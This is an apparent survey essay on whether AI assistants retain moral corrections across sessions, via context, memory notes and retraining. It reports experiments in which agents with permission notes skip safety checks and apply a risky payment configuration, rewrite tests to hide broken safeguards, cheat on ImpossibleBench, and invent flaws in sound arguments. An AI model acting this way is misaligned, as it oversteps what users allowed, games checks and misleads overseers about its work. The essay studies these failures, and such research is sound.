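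In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated instructions of this kind for up to ten rounds, keeping the earlier instructions and answers in the context. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, performance peaked after the first round and stayed there. When models had to write text without toxic language, the gains levelled off after about six rounds on average.

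Their explanation treats a model's reply as depending on a moral orientation m that the context brings out. In a simplified version, m is either moral or immoral, and

P(y | x; θ) = Σₘ P(y | m, x; θ) P(m | x; θ).

An instruction changes x, which makes the moral orientation more probable, but it doesn't change the weights θ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes a clean reply 95% of the time under the moral orientation and 30% of the time under the immoral one. If the moral orientation has a probability of 0.6, the model writes clean replies 69% of the time. An instruction that raises the probability to 0.9 raises the rate of clean replies to 88.5%. Repeating the instruction can add little after that, and in a new session without it the rate is 69% again.

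Liu, Mao and colleagues looked for such a shift inside Zephyr-7B, a small and now old model. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text, then measured how closely the intermediate numbers Zephyr computes matched the classifier's direction for non-toxic text. With moral instructions, the numbers moved towards the non-toxic direction and then settled. Zephyr's answers also varied less in meaning from one attempt to the next. Changes in the match predicted with about 83% accuracy whether this variation would rise or fall, but this correlation doesn't show what causes what.

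The shift was easy to undo. When the researchers inserted an immoral instruction in the second, fifth and eighth rounds, the internal measure of toxicity immediately rose sharply, even when every earlier instruction had been moral. They call the moral orientation irreversible, but this holds only while the instructions stay moral, so the change fails the test of robustness within the same conversation. If Maria's assistant worked this way, a single message from the angry client demanding a proper reason could undo her correction.

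Liu, Mao and colleagues see their results as support for the view that moral self-correction is superficial, in that the model draws on patterns from its training. On this view, a correction selects an existing way of answering rather than building a new one, and it has no effect once it leaves the context.

Larger models also change their answers when someone corrects them, at least on tasks without moral content. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests and then clarified what the user had meant. The models revised between 86% and 94% of their answers, depending on the type of task, according to a grader that was itself one of the two models. They did not always both acknowledge a correction and act on it in the same reply. In coding tasks they acknowledged 93.5% of corrections and acted on 86.4%, while in writing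 tasks they acknowledged 84.0% and acted on 94.3%.

Revised answers often kept traces of the misunderstanding. Maria's assistant might remove the mention of chemotherapy from its email but leave in a line asking for the client's patience at a difficult time. In a small test, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. This removed the measured traces and raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5%, which was still low. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a related problem in small models, which may repeat a failed command because its text is still in their context. When copying is the cause, a better explanation of the error doesn't help, and someone has to remove the failed text or block the model from producing it again.

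### Moral reasons and surface cues

It also matters what a corrected model is responding to, even within a session. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, tested this by asking small models questions that invite a stereotype. In one question, Mark and Margaret see a child crying alone in a playground, and the model has to say which of them lacks empathy. The right answer is that the text gives no way to tell.

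The researchers also asked the models whether a text contained a stereotype about a given group. When a model had corrected itself successfully, it answered this second question correctly at most 67% of the time. That is a low score for a yes-or-no question, since random guessing would get about 50%. A model could do well on the first task just by learning to reply that it can't tell. This habit would be too broad, because the model would also give that reply when a text did say who had walked past the child.

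They then trained very small models, with one and three billion weights, on short texts that described a situation, stated that a stereotype was present and gave the right way to respond. Leaving out the statement about the stereotype produced the best results in nine of ten comparisons. Replacing it with a fuller explanation of where the stereotype came from usually made the models worse than before this training.

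*Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same weakness. A model may reject a call to shoot immigrants but accept a proposal to donate a boat so that they can go home, although both are hostile to immigrants. The researchers trained small models to work out what a reply proposes, what would follow from it and which moral values it violates before correcting it. The paper's text and table conflict on whether this method handled implied bias better than a simpler search for offensive words, possibly because two columns are swapped.

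Another experiment is easier to interpret and closer to Maria's case. Chen and colleagues gave ordinary models, as part of their context, the diagnoses that the trained models had written. An eight-billion-weight Llama model chose the unbiased answer in 90.2% of the gender cases when the diagnoses were based on consequences and values, and in 58.9% when they were based only on a search for offensive words. Explaining what is wrong can therefore make a correction much more effective, if the explanation identifies the actual problem.

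They also replaced parts of the trained models' diagnoses with random material. The corrected replies then became more similar to the original offending content, with a similarity score of 0.715 instead of 0.660. The difference is modest, but it indicates that the models were making some use of the diagnoses. Telling a model why it was wrong can therefore affect what it writes next more than the results from Liu, Qi and colleagues would suggest.

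The audit by Lyu and colleagues provides some evidence about larger systems, but only about their behaviour before any correction. The researchers wrote 300 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the woman was an intimate partner or someone the man hardly knew. ChatGPT wrote the justification 4.4 times as often when she was a partner, and Claude did so 10.8 times as often. The pairs came mainly from types of request that had already caused failures, so these ratios don't describe ordinary use. Still, the woman's lack of consent was the same reason to refuse in both versions, but whether the systems refused depended heavily on how the request described her relationship to the man.

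### What an apology is worth

Maria's assistant apologised before it rewrote the email. The philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot can offer at most a rote apology, like the recorded one a bank plays to callers on hold. The philosopher Nick Smith describes the other extreme, an ideal with twelve features that he calls a categorical apology. These include accepting responsibility, identifying the moral principle that makes the act wrong and committing to reform, which for Smith means resisting opportunities to reoffend for the rest of one's life.

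In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, then asked what the topic had been. It had apologised before the user said what the mistake was. If any complaint produces an apology, the apology is not evidence that the system has recognised a fault.

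Not all of Magnus and colleagues' arguments depend on memory. They argue that apologising requires beliefs and intentions, including beliefs about oneself, and that chatbots have none. This is disputed, and they cite philosophers who think language models have something like beliefs. They also argue that accepting an apology presupposes that the apologiser can credibly commit to future conduct, which a chatbot cannot do if it loses the conversation when the user closes the window. Finally, they say that even if a chatbot later behaved better, this would not show that its apology had expressed a change of heart.

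The point about commitment closely fits the audit, in which the systems always acknowledged the failure and then almost always repeated it. Lyu and colleagues conclude that acknowledgement becomes "a weak signal of substantive safety". Some of the systems' first replies also support this. Of Claude's 54 failures, 43 combined a warning with the justification, and the sampled ones typically began by admitting that the behaviour was wrong, then justified it in the same reply.

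Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot has apologised only adds to a fiction about the chatbot. Treating its statements as assertions can be useful because they may be true of the world, just as someone can find a star by looking near Orion's belt without believing in Orion. They accept that apologies could become informative if a system apologised more for graver errors and refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong.

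### Improvement that lasts for one session

An apology could also be evidence of how the system will reply next. If Maria's correction improves the assistant's conduct for the rest of a long session, people other than Tom benefit. Magnus and colleagues say that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, which would supply something like Smith's commitment to reform. If the assistant promised to leave such details out for the rest of the conversation, Maria could check whether it did. If it promised never to include them again but had no way of keeping notes, she would have no reason to believe it.

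The improvement is real, but the evidence covers short stretches. Liu, Mao and colleagues repeated their instruction in every round of the same task, whereas Maria would correct the assistant once and then move on to different emails, so she would need the lesson to transfer. In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) uses an invented conversation to show how this could fail. A user has favism, an inherited condition in which some drugs destroy red blood cells. The assistant suggests aspirin and the user objects. The assistant drops the aspirin but doesn't apply the reason for the objection, and suggests an antibiotic that carries the same risk. Natangelo would count a correction as successful only if it changed later behaviour and the system recorded it as a standing commitment.

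Good conduct for the rest of the day would not refute the argument about a change of heart either, because Maria's message alone might have produced it. Researchers could test this by deleting the apology from the context, leaving her correction in place and comparing the later emails. If the emails were just as discreet, the apology had contributed nothing. If they were less discreet, the apology had worked as a reminder, perhaps because the assistant had restated the lesson in a form that was easier to apply. The wording would then have some practical value, but that would not make the apology an expression of remorse.

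Magnus and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot's apologetic replies help sustain customers' trust after it has failed them. Maria's trust may be partly justified within the session. The risk comes the next morning, when she remembers the apology and tells the assistant about Aisha's divorce in a session that contains neither the apology nor the correction.

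## Experiments with agents that keep notes between sessions

The systems that Lyu and colleagues retested had no record of the earlier conversation. An assistant with external memory can begin a new session with a note about an old one, although its weights are the same. Experiments show that such notes can carry a correction into later sessions, but also that agents often apply a remembered lesson where it doesn't belong. This is a serious problem for moral lessons because whether they apply depends so much on the circumstances.

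### How a correction becomes a note

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a system that gives a customer-service agent feedback on the result and an extra turn to reflect after it finishes a conversation. The agent writes a rule for what to do in a certain situation. A memory service called Spark stores the rule with a title and a question that a future agent might ask. In a later session, the agent searches Spark and reads the rules it returns before acting.

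Maria's lesson could go wrong during reflection, because her complaint is one message among many about wording and deadlines. *Decision Context* (2026) notes that users correct the same behaviour repeatedly, so only the latest correction counts. They also attach conditions, and a failure in one case may or may not point to failures in others. *MindMemOS* (2026) separates corrections for the current task from those for a particular kind of situation and those for the long term, and doesn't put the first kind in lasting storage. *TellOnce* (2026) creates no lasting rule if it can't reliably determine what the user wants or how widely the request applies. This prevents bad rules, but people who complain about a wrong rarely say how widely their complaint applies. Maria objected to one email, so a cautious system might treat her objection as an instruction for that email and discard it.

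The agent must then choose the note's wording. Tablan and colleagues tell it to leave out names and other personal facts, which would help here by keeping Tom's illness out of the note. They also tell it to describe what distinguishes the situation from similar ones, but to state the rule as a directive, without exceptions that the feedback doesn't contain. That format suits a bank procedure, but Maria didn't mention insurers in her complaint, so the rule would have no exception for the letter about Tom's sick pay.

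Spark may also change a rule after storing it. The service merges near-duplicates, removes old entries and derives more general rules from groups of similar ones. Maria's note could become part of a general rule about health information that no longer mentions confidences.

Retrieval is a separate risk. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, explain that most systems turn the current request and each stored note into lists of numbers, q and v, and score how closely they point in the same direction:

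S(q, v) = q · v / (‖q‖ ‖v‖).

The model then receives the few notes with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues add a variable A, which is 1 if a note may properly influence the request and 0 otherwise. They study notes with a high S but an A of 0. In one example, a request about a workplace email brings up a private medical fact because the two share vocabulary. They trained a small filter to judge notes against the request, which cut this leakage in GPT-4o-mini from 27.0% to 3.5%. But a filter can't recover a note that the search missed, which is the more likely failure when Maria's next problem is a divorce.

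Even if the model receives the right note, the model may ignore it, follow it too literally or apply it to a situation the note wasn't meant for.

### Notes about bank procedures

Tablan and colleagues tested their system on 97 banking tasks. In each task, an agent talked to a simulated customer and had to find the bank's rules among about 700 documents. It succeeded if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. The researchers ran every task four times, finishing one round of all 97 before starting the next.

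The experiment compared three versions of the agent. The first kept no notes, though it could search the documents. The second was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. The third was also given the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed.

With Mistral Large, an open-weight model, the agent without notes succeeded in 6.4% of conversations. The one-bit verdict raised this to 10.3%, and full corrections raised it to 17.0%. Corrections also raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. The timing suggests that the notes caused the improvement. All three Mistral agents did about equally well in the first round, before any task had repeated, and only the two with notes improved after that. The agent that received corrections solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth.

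Corrections were especially useful for hard tasks. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without notes, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and five with verdicts alone. After a failure, an agent with only the verdict could write down what to avoid but not what to do instead. An assistant is in much the same position when a user tells it only that it behaved badly.

Retention was weaker than these gains suggest. After solving a task, the Mistral agent that received corrections solved it again in the next round 65% of the time. The agent without notes did so 61% of the time, because some tasks were easy enough to solve repeatedly without them. The gap was larger for Sonnet 5, at 83% with corrections and 70% without notes. The verdict-only agent repeated its successes 88% of the time, but it had far fewer successes to repeat.

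The experiment is better evidence of persistence than of transfer, because the same tasks recurred. By the end of the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agents with notes did no better in that round than the agent without them. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. They argue that the agents were not merely looking up stored answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the agent had to recognise that a rule applied.

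Each model also worked with the other's notes. Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, succeeding in 28.9% of conversations. Sonnet's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with notes from Mistral, a much weaker model on these tasks. The notes therefore contained information about the tasks that another model could use.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, and they ran each condition only once. Their feedback was always correct, whereas a user's complaint may be mistaken or unfair. The lessons were also about procedure, such as which card to recommend or which form to file. An agent could follow them perfectly without knowing why they were right, because a correct list of actions doesn't include any moral reasons that it could remember.

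### Lessons that spread too far

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studies overgeneralization, where an agent applies a reasonable lesson in an unsuitable situation. The paper separates errors in writing, where the agent's note covers more than the user's words justified, from errors in reading, where the agent acts on a memory in situations the memory doesn't cover.

Let H be the original conversation and sc(H) the set of situations in which its lesson is justified. Let sc(m) be the situations that a memory m covers as written, and sc(m, π) those in which an agent π actually acts on it. A note is too broad if

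sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅,

which means that some situations are in sc(m) but not in sc(H). An unjustified action happens in a situation x that is in sc(m, π) but outside sc(H). If x is in sc(m), the agent followed an overbroad note. If x is outside sc(m), the agent overgeneralized in reading.

For Maria, sc(H) contains messages that would share something told to her in confidence with someone who doesn't need to know it. If the assistant writes the note "leave health details out of emails", her email to the caterer about her nut allergy is in sc(m) but outside sc(H), so an assistant that leaves out the allergy is following its note faithfully. If the note instead reads "don't tell people what colleagues told Maria in confidence unless they need to know", the email is outside sc(m), and leaving out the allergy is an error in reading the note.

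Liang and colleagues also show how often harmful actions result when a note omits a lesson's condition. Suppose that acting on a lesson is right only in its original context c₀, and that the agent applies the lesson in exactly the cases its note covers. Dropping the condition from the note then raises the rate of harmful actions from zero to P(x ≠ c₀). For example, if 60 of Maria's next 100 emails involving health (the numbers are invented) concerned her own appointments or facts that colleagues had asked her to pass on, the note about health details would spoil all 60.

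The formula covers only lessons that apply too broadly. The opposite set, sc(H) \ sc(m), contains situations that the lesson should cover but the note doesn't. The calendar invitation mentioning Aisha's divorce hearing is one of them, since it is neither an email nor about health. The same short note is therefore both too broad and too narrow, and testing only for excess breadth would miss the failure to transfer.

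### Permission notes and notes about harsh criticism

In the main experiments by Liang and colleagues, models first did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the model wrote a note. The researchers then started a new session and gave the model its note and a much riskier task.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted some test results and recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The user later asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model applied the configuration without comment in all ten runs with the note, but acted unsafely in none of the ten runs without memory.

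Depending on the type of task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check in 66–81% of runs with notes, and Opus 4.7 did so in 35–58%. Both did so in less than 1% of runs without memory. The notes came from coding chores, but the effect was about as strong in everyday tasks such as cancelling a care visit. The user had asked only for fewer interruptions, yet the models also skipped checks they could have made without asking the user.

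Much of the problem seems to come from how the notes are written. A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them. But notes it rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest. Supplying complete transcripts instead of notes also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to 10–60%. A transcript keeps the whole original context, so by the researchers' definition it can only cause errors in reading. Better wording would help Maria's assistant, but even a perfect note might not be enough to prevent unsafe actions.

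Another experiment is closer to moral correction because it starts with a complaint about harm. Users complained that people had reassured them in earlier feedback instead of correcting their errors, which led to setbacks such as a failed exam. The models wrote notes about this and later reviewed 40 sound arguments that the users claimed to have written.

Without memory, the models found false flaws in at most 4% of these arguments. With the notes, the rate rose to 46% for Opus 4.8, 54% for Fable 5, 61% for Opus 4.7 and 65% for Sonnet 5. One of Opus 4.7's notes came from a student who had asked for strict grading. It led the model to claim that a business argument contained a straw man, though the model had praised the same passage for rejecting a false choice when it didn't have the note.

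These cases may fall within the lesson's scope, since each model was reviewing a user's work and the users did want stricter reviews. But they wanted stricter reviews so that they would learn about real errors. The models became more critical instead of more accurate, which didn't serve that purpose. An assistant could make the same mistake with Maria's complaint by becoming secretive about everything when she had asked it to respect confidences.

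### Differences between models

Liang and colleagues also tested how agents use a remembered procedure. Agents kept notes as they repaired ten software tests that were outdated and needed changing. They then met a correct test that was failing because a security check or other safeguard was broken. Some rewrote the test so that it passed, which hid the fault. ImpossibleBench, another set of coding tasks, has tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass them only by cheating.

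| Model | Unsafe actions in everyday tasks, without memory and with permission notes | Broken safeguards hidden, without memory and with repair notes | Rise in cheating on ImpossibleBench with repair notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% and 79.0% | 11.0% and 78.0% | 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% and 57.6% | 12.0% and 76.8% | 19 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% and 39.1% | 3.2% and 82.3% | 16 points |
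| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% and 16.1% | 5.0% and 41.2% | 45 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% and 4.8% | 0% and 5.3% | 1 point |

Newer models handled permission better, but there is no general trend towards safer use of memory. With notes, Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of its ImpossibleBench runs, up from 29%. Fable 5 looks almost immune in the table, partly because a safety filter ended many of its sessions in the safeguard test. It still rejected more than half of the sound arguments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower permission notes than the Claude models, but its rate of hiding faults in the safeguard test still rose from 36% to 96%.

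The researchers chose later tasks outside the scope of each lesson, scripted the users and loaded the notes automatically. The rates therefore show how memory can affect an agent, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens with real users. Five of the six models came from Anthropic, where one of the researchers works.

### Notes that drift

A memory can influence an unrelated task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models memories of users' private habits and then asked them to choose settings for professional software. For example, a memory that a user skims novels could lead a model to choose a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, such memories shifted 38–83% of the critical settings towards worse values, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories. The researchers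 had refined the scenarios to maximise drift, so these are worst cases.

Dabas and colleagues also found a possible reason. In a Llama model, the memories shifted the internal activations in the same direction as an explicit order to be hasty or careless. When the researchers reversed this shift, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 affected cases. A note recording only that Maria was upset about a health detail might therefore work like an order to avoid the subject. Commercial memory software can make this more likely, since the three frameworks in the study often dropped the personal context and stored a preference as a general directive.

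Asking GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the rate only from 50% to 33%. A separate relevance filter removed every harmful memory in the benchmark, but it kept only 61% of the relevant memories when seeing their relevance took several steps of reasoning. Recognising that a complaint about chemotherapy bears on a divorce hearing takes that kind of reasoning, so a filter strict enough to prevent overreach could also prevent transfer.

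Notes can also change as the software rewrites them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. The software drops the word "mildly" in one summary and writes in a later one that the user loves very spicy food, so the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. This is an illustration, not an experimental result, but a moral rule could lose its conditions in the same way.

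Lam and colleagues reason that if each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total after T rewrites can grow to Tε. If the system instead checks its notes against the original record every N rewrites, the error stays at or below about Nε, provided each check repairs the note. This safeguard requires the system to keep the original conversation, which in Maria's case would mean keeping Tom's diagnosis to preserve a lesson about not spreading it.

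Users also can't rely on conversation to repair a bad note. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies agents that adopt a user's claim and carry it into later sessions. When the user took the claim back in conversation, the rate of later failures fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% in one agent and from 37.9% to 35.1% in another. Editing the stored notes over two turns worked better. A strong instruction given when the agent wrote its notes also worked better, lowering the failure rate to about 30%, roughly the level of agents that carried nothing over. If Maria's assistant has stored a bad version of her lesson, she may need to edit the note as well as correct the assistant in conversation.

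### Corrections with explicit conditions

Some systems are designed to record from the start when a correction applies. *TellOnce* stores each rule with its scope, its exceptions and the user's supporting words, so that a later correction can revise the rule instead of adding a competing one. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives an example in which an agent asked to find people aged at least 18 in a database searches for ages above 18 and misses those who are exactly 18. The correction is stored with the condition that the request includes the boundary value, so the agent should not apply it to a later request for people strictly over 18.

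*Jev-DLC* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) stores a more rigid kind of correction. The system picks one option from a list, and the user either accepts it or names the option that should replace it. A record outside the model, at most 324 bytes per user, tracks how often the user chose each kind of option and which options replaced which. The model's weights stay fixed. In a test where the system chose among 15 movie tags, accuracy rose from 39.44% without the record to 44.83% with it. For decisions made after at least two earlier pieces of feedback, accuracy was 56.07% with the record and 41.58% without it.

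The mathematics shows how such a correction spreads. Suppose the user replaces option b with option a. The system represents the difference between them as a list of numbers, d. If the difference between two later options is d′, the correction shifts the system's preference between them by

τ d′ · d,

where τ is the size of the update. The correction has a large effect when the two differences point in similar directions and none when they are at right angles. How far Maria's lesson reached would then depend on whether the model's numbers treated illness and divorce alike. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether corrections stayed within their proper scope, and a competing method did better overall in a second test, where the options kept changing.

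They justify discarding the user's words by assuming that the words reveal nothing about the user's preferences beyond which option the user chose. That assumption is reasonable for movie tags but false for moral correction. Maria's replacement email shows what she wanted this time, while her explanation shows which other emails should change.

### The missing moral experiment

No published experiment seems to have stored a user's moral criticism and then tested an agent on new moral cases. The six moral scenarios in *Black Box Deployed* (2025) all came from one session without stored memory. The paper calls them "ethical snapshots" and acknowledges that they can't capture moral learning. Several other experiments come closer to such a test.

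*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) placed agents in a simulation where they could take power from a forbidden source. After each violation, the system added a memory stating that the agent's simulated level of the stress hormone cortisol had risen. For one model in a setting with few resources, average violations fell from 6.90 without these memories to 3.90 with them. The memories recorded an unpleasant consequence within the same simulation, so they resemble Gogoshin's description of blame as conditioning more than Maria's explanation.

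The design in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) does use reasons. When an agent neglects a moral obligation, a judge names the obligation and the facts that create it. The agent adds this to its rules, which guarantees that its moral reasoning will follow the judge, but only when the same morally relevant facts recur. The agent is also not a language model. Before Maria's assistant could apply such a rule to a new email, it would have to work out which facts about the email mattered, which is the difficult part.

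Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, gave language models a choice between avoiding harm to someone else and gaining more for themselves. Explicit feedback from the person harmed affected the models differently, and they did not respond as people typically do. A complaint saved in an agent's notes could therefore affect some models differently from others, even if the notes preserved it word for word.

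A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could correct an assistant over Tom's email, let it write a note, and then open a new session. There they could use Aisha's hearing to test transfer, the nut allergy to test scope, and an angry client to test robustness. They could also remove the reason from some of the notes to see whether including it makes a difference.

### Whether a stored rule is the model's own disposition

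Even if an assistant passed those tests, one could still object that the model was only looking up a rule and that the disposition wasn't its own. A person's honesty can't normally be deleted or transferred to someone else. Feng and colleagues' system, however, goes back to its original behaviour as soon as someone resets the record. When Tablan and colleagues gave one model's notes to another, the second model did better because of feedback it had never received.

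People also rely on notes, though, like the secretary whose book of clients' wishes makes her better at her job. And something can be a disposition even if it is easy to delete. A brain injury can remove a person's patience, but that doesn't mean the person was never patient. Deletion is better understood as a threat to robustness, which is more serious for software because deleting something takes so little effort.

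A small experiment suggests that stored memory can hold something like a tendency. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a description of itself as careful, replaced it with one that favoured quick and confident action, and let the agent build up memories. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories. On a scale of decisiveness, agents scored 2.0 with the careful description alone, 7.0 with the bold description and its memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

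(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The trial covered only five tasks and used one model as the judge. Still, the tendency outlasted the instruction that produced it, with no change to the weights.

The comparison with the secretary is limited because she would notice if her book went missing and start a new one, knowing what it is for. An assistant that loses its notes will probably write emails as it did before Maria corrected it and show no sign that anything is missing. The habit of checking notes may also come from outside the model. Tablan and colleagues' agents chose when to search their memory, but only after a reminder in the customer's first message told them to.

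The disposition therefore seems to belong to the assistant, including its notes, and not to the model alone. The definition of a lasting disposition doesn't require the agent's reason to be stored in any particular place. The assistant is responding to Maria's reason if the note contains it and the assistant's emails change appropriately when the reason changes. If the note contains only "no health details", the assistant has a lasting habit but not the disposition she wanted.

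On this answer, the disposition depends on the model reading the note as well as on the note itself. If a developer replaces the underlying model, Maria's note may stay the same while her assistant's conduct changes, because the new model applies it in different situations. Notes can supply facts and reasons, but the ability to judge when they apply comes largely from the model's weights. If an assistant keeps misreading good notes, its developer may have to retrain the model.

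## Experiments that train corrections into a model's weights

Retraining can build a correction into a model's weights, so the assistant doesn't have to find it in a stored note. Training can do this for skills and, in a few experiments, for moral conduct. The result depends heavily on how the trainer turns a complaint into a training signal.

### How a complaint changes the weights

Training lowers a number called the loss, L(θ), which is high when the model does badly on a training example. A computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, which gives new weights θ′:

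θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ).

The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of those effects, and η sets the size of the step.

To train the model on Maria's complaint, the trainer has to construct a loss. The simplest method uses a chosen example, here the rewritten email y⁺. The loss is −log P(y⁺ | x; θ), which falls as the model becomes more likely to write that email in response to the original request x.

A preference pair adds the rejected draft, y⁻. Let r(y) = P(y | x; θ) / P(y | x; θ₀), which measures how much more probable a reply has become since training began with weights θ₀. A common method called direct preference optimization uses the loss

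−log σ(β[log r(y⁺) − log r(y⁻)]),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given difference counts. The loss falls as the rewritten email gains probability relative to the draft.

Trainers can also give each reply a score, called a reward, such as −1 for a thumbs-down. The model writes many replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

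None of these methods needs Maria's reason for complaining. The rewritten email leaves out the chemotherapy, but it is also shorter and mentions Friday, and the pair doesn't show which difference mattered. With hundreds of varied pairs, the irrelevant differences might cancel out, but one complaint supplies only one pair. A reward carries even less information because it reduces her message to a number.

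### Why later training can erase the lesson

Suppose that a month later the developer trains the same weights to write warmer, more forthcoming emails. If L₁ is the loss on Maria's lesson and L₂ is the loss for warmth, one small step of the new training changes L₁ by about

−η ∇L₁ · ∇L₂.

The new training strengthens her lesson (L₁ falls) if the two gradients point in similar directions and weakens it (L₁ rises) if they point in opposite directions. Learning to be more forthcoming about why a report is late could easily weaken the lesson, and the developer might not notice, because the new loss measures only warmth.

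*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) states that repeated updates often cause catastrophic forgetting, even when engineers train only a small adapter. The usual defence is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Other methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Both defences protect only the earlier lessons that the trainer included.

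### One user's adapter and everyone's model

A service could update Maria's adapter every night using that day's conversations. Those conversations might contain only two or three corrections, so each would have a large effect, and probably nobody would check them before the update.

Retraining the shared model is slower and draws on many people's data. Staff can choose the data and test the new model before release. Maria's complaint would have little influence by itself, but a mistaken lesson would reach every user. Experiments on nightly updates are therefore weak evidence about shared models, and vice versa.

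### A year of nightly lessons

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied nightly updates over unusually long periods. Each run, which Kongsilp calls a life, started with a small, frozen Qwen3 model and a trainable adapter. The model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts to use for training, and that night the adapter learned from those and the 150 most recent training examples. The longest of the 127 lives lasted a year. In most lives, the model searched a simulated online shop for products that matched a request.

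The first experiment varied the judge. When the judge knew the true outcome of each purchase, the models scored an average of 63 out of 100 after 14 days on requests they had never trained on. Models that didn't train scored 14. Models that judged their own attempts averaged 55 on day 7 but 27 on day 14. Self-judging models that also saw the user's words did no better, falling from 45 to 23 over the same week.

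Kongsilp ran five models of this last kind for a year. Their scores peaked at about 52 on day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and averaged 5 at the end of the year, with three models at zero. A single model that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 for most of the year. None of the four adapter designs tested prevented the decline, though some were meant to protect earlier learning. These models had something similar in practice to weakness of will, if that means failing to act on what one has learned, although Altehenger and Menges expected machines to avoid it.

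Before training, the models bought something in only 19% of test tasks. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they did so in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. The models had mainly learned the simple skill of finishing a purchase. Learning to handle confidences requires finer judgement, so the results may not carry over.

### Learning from polite thanks

Kongsilp also built a separate model, the "feedback sense", to judge the shopping model's attempts using only the user's reaction. Nightly training did not change this model. Its second version was given reactions more like those of real people.

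One of these users wanted men's loafers in size 6.5, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The feedback sense gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence, so the model trained on this failure that night. In three of the five lives, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night. Its scores in those lives fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

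An invented example shows how ordinary politeness can produce so many bad lessons. A model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 300 succeed. Users praise 270 of the successes (90%) and thank the model for 140 of the 700 failures (20%). If the system treats both reactions as approval, 140 of its 410 lessons (34%) are wrong, even though users responded favorably to successes much more often than to failures.

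The problem grows as the model gets worse. If only 100 attempts succeed and users keep the same habits, the system collects 90 good lessons and 180 bad ones, so 67% are bad. Training on those lessons may leave even fewer successes to learn from the next day.

Across 97 of the 14-day lives, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp acknowledges that this figure is partly circular, since a model that has collapsed has only failures left to learn from. It also reflects differences between the judges, and excluding the lives that learned from true outcomes weakens it to −0.61.

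The first night gives firmer evidence because the models had not yet diverged. Seven of the 20 shopping lives with a feedback sense learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 0 to 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower never learned anything.

A third version of the feedback sense first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It counted only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but had dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Very few of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for models that learned from true outcomes. The small number of lessons doesn't fully explain the decline, because some lives in an earlier experiment kept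 their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

### When the user can't see the wrong

The last experiment used customer-service tasks such as cancelling flights. The simulated customers could not see the company's database, so they often sincerely thanked the model for a task it had not completed. The feedback sense classified their thanks correctly, but only 20% of the conversations it accepted had ended with the task completed. For the larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, the average success rate across three lives fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

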